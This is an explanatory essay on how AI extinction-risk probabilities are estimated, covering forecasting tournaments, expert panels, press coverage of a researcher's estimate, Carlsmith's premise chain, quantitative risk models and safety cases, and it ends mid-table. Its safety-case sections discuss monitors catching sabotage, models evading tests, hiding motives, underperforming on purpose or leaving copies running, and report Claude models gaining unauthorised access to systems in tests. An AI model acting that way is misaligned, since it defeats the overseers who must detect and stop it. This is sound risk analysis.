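Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions about future events and reward the most accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conceded that such tournaments are badly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for the long-term outcomes are hard to find.

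The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and Tetlock helped to run, lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. Participants answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. These predictions are a substitute for outcomes that are too far off to wait for or that nobody would survive.

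In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates varied widely within each group.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
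|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of 8, but the 25th and 75th percentiles among the AI experts alone (0.25% and 12%) differ by a factor of 48. A policymaker who consulted one AI expert at random could easily get an estimate that low or that high.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many members of that movement consider human extinction from AI a leading concern. Attrition may have changed the groups further, since 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

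The form of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. When the researchers asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, the estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but expected it to be smaller among people who had already thought about the subject or were used to working with probabilities.

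Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially moved the other in four months of argument. People who weighed all the evidence impartially should have moved closer after sharing it. Karger and colleagues think that participants instead looked for evidence confirming their views, which is easier when no one can be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not their short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

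Some participants had simpler explanations. They recalled written exchanges with hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. If they are right, a better-run debate might have changed more minds.

In a later, smaller study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

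No method of averaging can settle such a disagreement, and the choice of method can change the combined estimate by a factor of about 40. For the two groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%, the geometric mean is 1.5%, and the harmonic mean is 0.24%. Cooke's model uses a weighted arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean gave statistically inaccurate forecasts in 18 of the 33 studies, which is evidence against using it, but those were forecasts of ordinary quantities.

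### What the first answers showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

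| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. By Bayes' rule, each result favours the experts' view of AI progress by that same factor. The combined factor is much smaller than the product of the four, which is 65, because the results are not independent. All four reflect the same surprise about how fast language models improved. They are also evidence about the speed of progress, and a person can expect fast progress without expecting it to cause deaths.

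Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which favors the no-change rule. On questions about whether a catastrophe will happen, that rule would score perfectly every year until the first catastrophe.

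Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and the group median was more accurate than most of the group's members. But it did not beat the trend rule either.

So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Its correlations with estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, and the next batch of answers will not arrive until 2030. For now, the results give no reason to choose the 3% estimate over the 0.38% estimate.

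Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and again found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These errors are a reason to raise the low estimates of extinction risk if those estimates depend on slow progress, but they matter less if the estimates depend on a belief that people would notice and correct dangerous behaviour in time.

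### Newer panels

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 of them and finds that differences between experts account for only about half of the total variation in the forecasts. The rest is each expert's own uncertainty, which a chart of their best guesses leaves out.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The overall figures come from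 the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a similar panel of language models.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall estimate | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. The institute recruited different people for the newer estimate of 5%, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried. The split into scenarios is more useful than the overall figure because it separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress, which will be resolved within a few years, from disagreement about what rapid progress would lead to.

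Other surveys from 2026 give much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But they could count an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, whereas the standing panel's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

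The institute's own panel also gave high probabilities when asked about a low threshold of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together these imply a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031. Much of the apparent gap between the surveys therefore comes from how they define "catastrophic".

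Estimates also depend on who is asked and which average is reported. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard discussion of AI risk. It used a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, slightly modified from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The audience members, who had chosen to attend, had a median of around 50% before anyone spoke.

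### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, but extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.

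Forecasters can also derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact energy relates to frequency and damage. Nobody has comparable equations for technological progress and government. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic could accept if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record can exist for extinction, because the event is too rare, too far in the future and too unlike the ones that forecasters have predicted.

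They support the point about rarity with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under logarithmic scoring, where a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion. They conclude that no track record could be enough to identify a forecaster who systematically overestimates very small risks.

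The hundred million depends on an unusual assumption, which is that F and G forecast different events. Luck in which events each one gets then swamps the small difference in skill. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so most of that luck cancels out. Write ε for G's floor of 1%. The two forecasts differ only when the true probability is below ε. On those events, F's lead over G under logarithmic scoring averages about ε/4 per event, with a variance that is also about ε/4. For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The number of events required is

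1.645² × (ε/4) ÷ (ε/4)² = 10.8/ε ≈ 1,100.

Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so F and G would need to forecast about 110,000 events of all kinds, about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. They would need only 1,100 if the organisers chose only events with true probabilities below 1%. About five or six of those would happen, whereas G would have predicted eleven.

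Detecting a forecaster like G is therefore difficult but possible, though it takes longer for smaller probabilities. Under the 3/n rule, rejecting a repeated estimate of one in 10,000 as much too high requires about 30,000 independent forecasts, with none of the predicted events happening. A good record on thousands of rare events would also have to come from events like storms, bankruptcies and coups. It would be weak evidence about AI extinction, which lacks a reference class, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue first. The correction doesn't affect that part of their argument, and the missing correlation in the tournament data is consistent with it.

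They also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages overestimates, since anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

The point about scoring is weaker than it looks, because the average that the score rewards is the right number for most decisions. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. The score rewards reporting about 1%, and someone equally likely to face either risk does face a risk of about 1% overall.

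Evidence from 2025 shows that the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and less accurate on AI. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone relying on the tournament's numbers should use the superforecasters' lower ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a political principle about who must justify restrictions, and it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

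A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They recommend policies that work for a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether these policies should also help if the risk is high.

Another reader objected that the probability isn't well defined. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. An estimate of 5% could be the probability if safety work stops, if it continues as now, or after allowing for how governments respond to such estimates.

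Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments treating a personal judgement as though it were based on a method. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they support forecasts of measurable AI milestones. Narayanan also co-wrote the white paper on the institute's expert panel.

### How a personal estimate became a statistic

One public estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned and warned about the dangers of superintelligence, Hubinger responded on X that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He gave no calculation and presented the number as his own belief.

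News coverage soon dropped some of the qualifications. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than 10%" and attributed the claim to Hubinger, but its headline left out the time limit. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported Hubinger's view that current risks are low, but changed "more than 10%" to "10%".

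The headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, attributed the number to Hubinger. The publisher, Fox Business, gave the web page a different title, which described a senior official admitting that the risk "is greater than 10 percent". Because people admit facts they already know, this wording suggests that Anthropic had measured the risk and that Hubinger had let the result slip.

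Critics made similar mistakes. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post accurately and objects that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign", but then restates it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread over the period to the end of 2030 is more than 2% a year.

The event being estimated can change as well as the date. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of human extinction at 25%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports his estimate as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. Scribner also notes that people use "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for such estimates, to mean anything from extinction to a loss of control over society.

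*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that better reporting would not solve the problem, because a percentage from a senior researcher implies expertise and evidence that do not exist. Most people who hear the number assume that an expert estimated it from data, as an epidemiologist would from earlier outbreaks. Gold thinks researchers should explain what could go wrong and leave out the number. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, partly agrees. He has put the risk at 10–20% but has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

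Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The usual way to hold forecasters to account is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for human extinction. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people can check and which may provide evidence about larger ones.

Without the number, though, a listener could not have told how likely Hubinger thought the outcome was, because "AI could kill all humans" is true whether the probability is one in a million or one in two. His number shows that he considers the danger large enough to act on, and it commits him to a claim that others can question. Numbers can still mislead people about tone. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because her estimate was only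 15%.

Readers can treat Hubinger's estimate as one expert's answer and compare it with others. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 5% chance if progress by 2030 is rapid. Hubinger put the chance that everyone would die within ten years at more than 10%.

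## Building a probability from a chain of steps

A forecaster can split a catastrophe into steps that must all happen, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. This shows more of the reasoning than Hubinger's number, which came without a calculation, and lets critics object to a particular step rather than only offer a different number.

The method uses a rule of probability that always holds:

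P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the steps don't have to be independent, unlike the component failures in a fault tree. The difficulty is estimating these conditional probabilities well.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind for misaligned AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming the premises above it are true, and shows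 the effect of raising each one by ten percentage points (with the last capped at 100%).

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product | Ten points higher | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 68% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 50% | 34% |
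| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 75% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 12.7% |

An existential catastrophe, in his usage, is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

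All six estimates are judgments rather than measured frequencies. The 65% for feasibility is a personal forecast that draws on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. The others come from weighing arguments. For example, Carlsmith gives only 40% to the premise about alignment difficulty because testing should reveal many problems before deployment and training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. He gives 65% to a trillion-dollar failure because, once such systems exist and look attractive, he expects the less responsible developers to use them and others to follow.

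Raising every estimate by ten percentage points, a small change for judgements like these, multiplies the result by two and a half. Lowering them by the same amount gives 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

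In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new values for the premises, but the table shows that fairly modest changes to them would be enough to raise the estimate that far.

Readers can also substitute their own numbers. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made feasibility certain can replace 65% with 100%, which gives 7.9%. That may still be too low, because the estimates for later steps cover every date up to 2070. Carlsmith chose 40% for alignment difficulty partly because he thought 50 years was a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have less time, and that estimate should probably rise too.

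### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, thinks this style of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, makes almost anything look improbable. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, a 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have meant a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

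Yudkowsky identifies three errors that forecasters make. They don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for what they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so each additional stage lowers the product. Carlsmith had listed much the same problems in his report.

A made-up example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 20% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 55% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 9%. The correct answer is

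½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ = 33%.

A forecaster who correctly conditions each step on the earlier ones gets the same answer, with factors of 55%, 77%, 87% and 89%. The factors rise because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies the objection to Carlsmith's 5% figure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and the 5% figure lies between the two. Soares estimates the premises of a three-premise version of the argument at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises give 69%, and he takes the drop as a sign that he is prone to the same bias.

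Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version himself as a check. His estimates of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is less reassuring because he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. To one decimal place, the short version gives 4.6% and the long one 5.1%. This is slightly incoherent, since the short version requires less and so can't be less probable, but the discrepancy is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

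His main reply is that some outcomes do require many things to happen. The chance that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and a forecaster who estimated it all at once might miss that. He also thinks the premises must match the real structure of the problem, so if one hidden cause drives several steps, the forecaster should make that cause a premise. For AI, he suggests that very fast progress or general incompetence in institutions could be such a cause. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and either how soon powerful systems arrive or how well society responds. Much of the dispute depends on whether the steps share a cause, as in the careless world, or are mostly separate uncertainties.

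Carlsmith agrees that his figure is a lower bound because it omits some routes. People might build power-seeking systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident. In the report, he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In his reply to Soares, he doubts that they make up more than half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would at most double the estimate.

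The same bias can also make a catastrophe look too likely. Soares illustrates this with a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that people could survive without meeting all three conditions, for instance if the problem were easy but the researchers mediocre. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly complains that readers will estimate a lower risk if they think about avoiding a catastrophe than if they think about reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

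A more recent exchange concerns a chain whose author says explicitly that he conditions each step on the ones before it. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gives ordinary training a 70% chance of making them safe. If that fails, he gives better alignment methods a 70% chance, and if those fail too, a 60% chance that people see near misses and shut the systems down. Finally, he allows a 20% chance that the AI could not defeat humanity anyway. The probability that all of these protections fail is

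0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replies that forecasters who say they are conditioning may still not be doing it well enough. He especially objects to taking a detached "outside view" of each step, because a forecaster several steps into a chain is already imagining a very particular world. By that method, someone who gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years would conclude that superintelligence has a 63% chance of killing everyone in that time.

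The blogger's second alignment step depends on his first. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than he expected, so the better methods are also less likely to work. Cutting their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the final estimate to 5.2%.

A forecaster can write "given the earlier steps" beside a factor without having taken those steps into account, and nobody can check this from the product alone. These numbers could still be right despite this objection. A forecaster can at least compare the product with a direct estimate of the same event and investigate any large difference.

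### From attackers to damage

Carlsmith estimated each step from general arguments. The research organisation SaferAI has tried to tie the steps to measurements. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure that they developed mostly on cyberattacks. They begin by choosing representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For each scenario they then estimate

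yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The probability that an attack succeeds depends on the tactics it requires, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, that the three tactics in an attack succeed with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, and that a successful attack causes $2 million in damage. One attempt in ten succeeds, so the expected damage is $40 million a year. This is the baseline risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI.

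The next task is to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Murray and colleagues look for key risk indicators, measurable signs such as an AI model's score on a hacking benchmark. Using a version of the Delphi method, they ask experts how a given score would change each number in the risk model. If an AI model with a certain score doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success at the second tactic from 40% to 80%, the expected damage in the example would rise to $160 million. Analysts can reuse the relationship the experts work out when a new AI model gets a higher score. The researchers are also testing whether language models can stand in for human experts, who are scarce.

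Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every number. The analysts fit probability distributions to these answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws one value from each distribution and calculates the damage. The results form a distribution of possible damage, which lets the analysts make statements close in form to a numerical tolerance claim, such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

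Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, but the extensive testing they report is on cyberattacks, where AI is already raising the risk. They acknowledge that even in that field there is little data on harm traceable to AI. Still, there are records of cyberattacks from before AI, and one study they discuss drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on how common they are.

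Most of the terms in the equation have no counterpart for misalignment. The attacker is the model itself, so nobody can count attackers as separate groups with separate motives. There are no past attempts near catastrophic scale to count. The baseline without AI is zero by definition, so experts have nothing to adjust upwards. A hacking benchmark measures a skill that a criminal could use directly, whereas a good score on a test of a model's motives may only mean that the model recognised the test. The method could still help with parts of the problem, such as estimating how easily a model that was already trying to escape could break into a particular system.

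### Simulating a loss of control

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes one attempt, by the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, to simulate the whole chain for misaligned AI. The project's researchers turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model with about 150 elements. Users can enter their own probabilities or use those of the AI safety researchers who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy.

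| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Probability of each premise | The user's judgement, or the reviewers' estimates |
| Uncertainty about each premise | The spread of the reviewers' estimates |
| Force of broad arguments, such as the comparison between AI and a more intelligent species | The user's judgement |
| Weight on each expert and each kind of argument | The user's judgement |

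These inputs are all estimates rather than counts of events. The median reviewer's estimates imply a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe, but the reviewers' answers vary enormously, and a few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown. The researchers think it would be hard to defend a decision based on any average of such different answers, so they fit a probability distribution to the spread of answers. In this distribution, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

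These percentages describe opinion among people like the reviewers, not how often civilisations lose control of AI. The model represents that opinion more accurately than a single average would, but if the reviewers share a mistaken assumption, the simulation will reproduce it however many times it runs.

Simulation can also make guesses look much more precise than they are. Suppose an analyst lists six routes to a loss of control and guesses that each has a probability between 1% and 3%, most likely 2%. Adding them gives about 12%. If the computer draws the six values independently, errors in different directions mostly cancel, and 90% of the totals fall between about 10.4% and 13.6%. If the analyst is equally optimistic or pessimistic about all six, the errors add up instead, and the range is 7.9% to 16.1%. Running more simulations would locate the ends of either range more exactly, but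 it would not show that 1% and 3% were sensible limits.

Murray and colleagues believe that ranges and simulation let them make overall claims with high confidence. That is reasonable when the ranges summarise records of real attacks. For loss of control, the confidence would come mostly from the shape of the distributions the analyst chose.

### Shared failures and missing scenarios

Apart from any errors in the estimates, the events in a chain can themselves depend on one another. Safeguards that rely on copies of one AI model could all fail together, like aircraft channels that share a power supply. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then greatly understate the risk.

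If many AI systems were copies of a single model, a large accident could also more easily lead to a complete loss of control. Carlsmith treats going from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of humanity as a separate step with a 40% chance, partly because people would have time to respond. If the systems that caused the damage were copies of a model running in thousands of companies, the other copies might do the same in similar circumstances. But once people found the fault in one copy, they would know to look for it in all of them.

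Touzet and colleagues write that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. They suggest using Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event changes with the events that influence it, and copulas, functions that specify how strongly uncertain quantities vary together. Both let an analyst include a dependency, but the analyst still has to estimate its strength without any record of AI safeguards failing together.

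Missing scenarios are a more basic obstacle to a tolerance claim. Murray and colleagues say that the range of possible scenarios is too large to model in full, so they choose representative ones. Harms lists several routes that the blogger's five steps omit, including a single power-hungry system among many safe ones, and AI systems gradually outcompeting people. Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios an analyst has thought of gives only a lower bound on the total risk. Showing that the risk is below some limit requires an upper bound, and therefore an argument that the omitted scenarios are improbable too. Rasmussen's team faced this problem with reactors, even though the designers knew what every part was for.

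### Finding the disagreement

Breaking an estimate into steps can show where two people disagree, even when the product of the steps is unreliable. Soares's result for the six premises is about 13 times Carlsmith's. They differ most on the difficulty of building safe systems (90% for Soares, 40% for Carlsmith) and the chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into complete disempowerment (95% against 40%). These two premises account for a factor of 5.3, and the other four for a factor of 2.5. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for only those two, his estimate would rise from 5% to 27%. Resolving their disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive would narrow the gap much less.

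The researchers who built the simulation model hope it will focus debates about AI on specific assumptions and goals. They cite a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. By their account, introducing a model focused that discussion in this way, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. Those organisations could study the platforms and the marine life around them, which is harder to do with AI systems that don't exist yet.

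Some of the intermediate steps are observable. Carlsmith's estimates imply a 14% chance that power-seeking AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and Soares's imply 73%. Such a disaster would at first favour Soares's estimates by about five to one. But if people then contained it, the combined evidence would favour Carlsmith's by about two to one, because his estimates imply an 8% chance of a disaster that stops short of disempowerment and Soares's imply less than 4%.

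## Putting a number on confidence in a safety case

Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe could happen. A developer that wants to deploy a model has to argue that the model won't cause one. It can do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. An assessor can give each part of the argument a probability and use simple rules to combine these into a probability for the whole.

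### From a top claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to test. In their safety case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a common notation with three elements. Claims are statements about the system, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and arguments are the reasons the evidence or sub-claims justify a claim.

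Suppose that a company wants a model to write code on its internal servers. The top claim is that the model will not cause a catastrophe there through misalignment. The company offers three sub-claims:

- A monitor flags any attempt at sabotage within an hour.
- Staff shut the model down within an hour of a flag.
- No act of sabotage can do catastrophic harm in less than two hours.

The argument also needs a side-claim, an assumption that makes the reasoning valid. In this case, the side-claim is that shutting down the model ends the attempt, because the model has not left a copy of itself or a harmful program running elsewhere.

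The evidence for the monitor might be that it flagged all 1,000 sabotage attempts that testers staged. By the 3/n rule, this supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of similar attempts it would miss. Applying that bound to real sabotage is a further step, which needs its own side-claim that real attempts would resemble the staged ones.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would weaken part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. Proof that the monitor had missed a real attempt would rebut the claim. Proof that the testers had tuned the monitor on the same 1,000 attempts would undermine the evidence. A reviewer could accept the test results but object that a model that knew about the monitor would use methods the testers had not thought of. This objection undercuts the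 inference from the evidence to the claim.

Developers are likely to overlook defeaters in a safety case for their own product, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that challengers inside the company, and then outside it, try to refute the argument. They cite outside reviewers who discovered that a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident.

The coding example is a control argument, in which the claim is that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm. In an inability argument, the claim is that the model could not cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the model could cause the harm but will not.

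Inability is the easiest of these to test, although a model might deliberately underperform. Barrett and colleagues thought in early 2025 that inability arguments might be enough for the models of the time. Claude models have since gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, so developers of the strongest models will increasingly need the other two types. Trustworthiness is the hardest to establish because it depends on evidence about a model's motives, which a model can hide if it recognises a test.

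### A probability inside the claim

A probability stated in a claim is separate from an assessor's confidence in the claim, as in the tolerance claims that regulators use. The company could claim that the model will not cause a catastrophe, or only that the chance of a catastrophe in a year of use is below one in 10,000. An assessor might be 95% confident in the second claim.

A weaker claim is easier to believe, so the company can gain confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues report that assurance researchers recommend stating any probability a developer wants to establish in the claim itself. The engineers then have to argue for that number with methods that suit the system, instead of making an absolute claim and applying a general formula to it afterwards.

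### Seven components

Barrett and colleagues assessed part of a safety case with a method called Assurance 2.0. Its creators, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that assessors assign probabilities only after two other steps. They first check that the logic is valid and the evidence is strong enough. They then look for defeaters, and the developer must refute each one, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt is minor.

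The case concerned cyber misuse. Barrett and colleagues examined one part of it, the claim that if someone used the model for a new type of cyberattack, the developer would detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. The table gives the probabilities they made up to illustrate the method. Each leaf (a sub-claim at the bottom of the argument) has one probability given its evidence, and the side-claim connecting the leaf to that evidence has another.

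| Sub-claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
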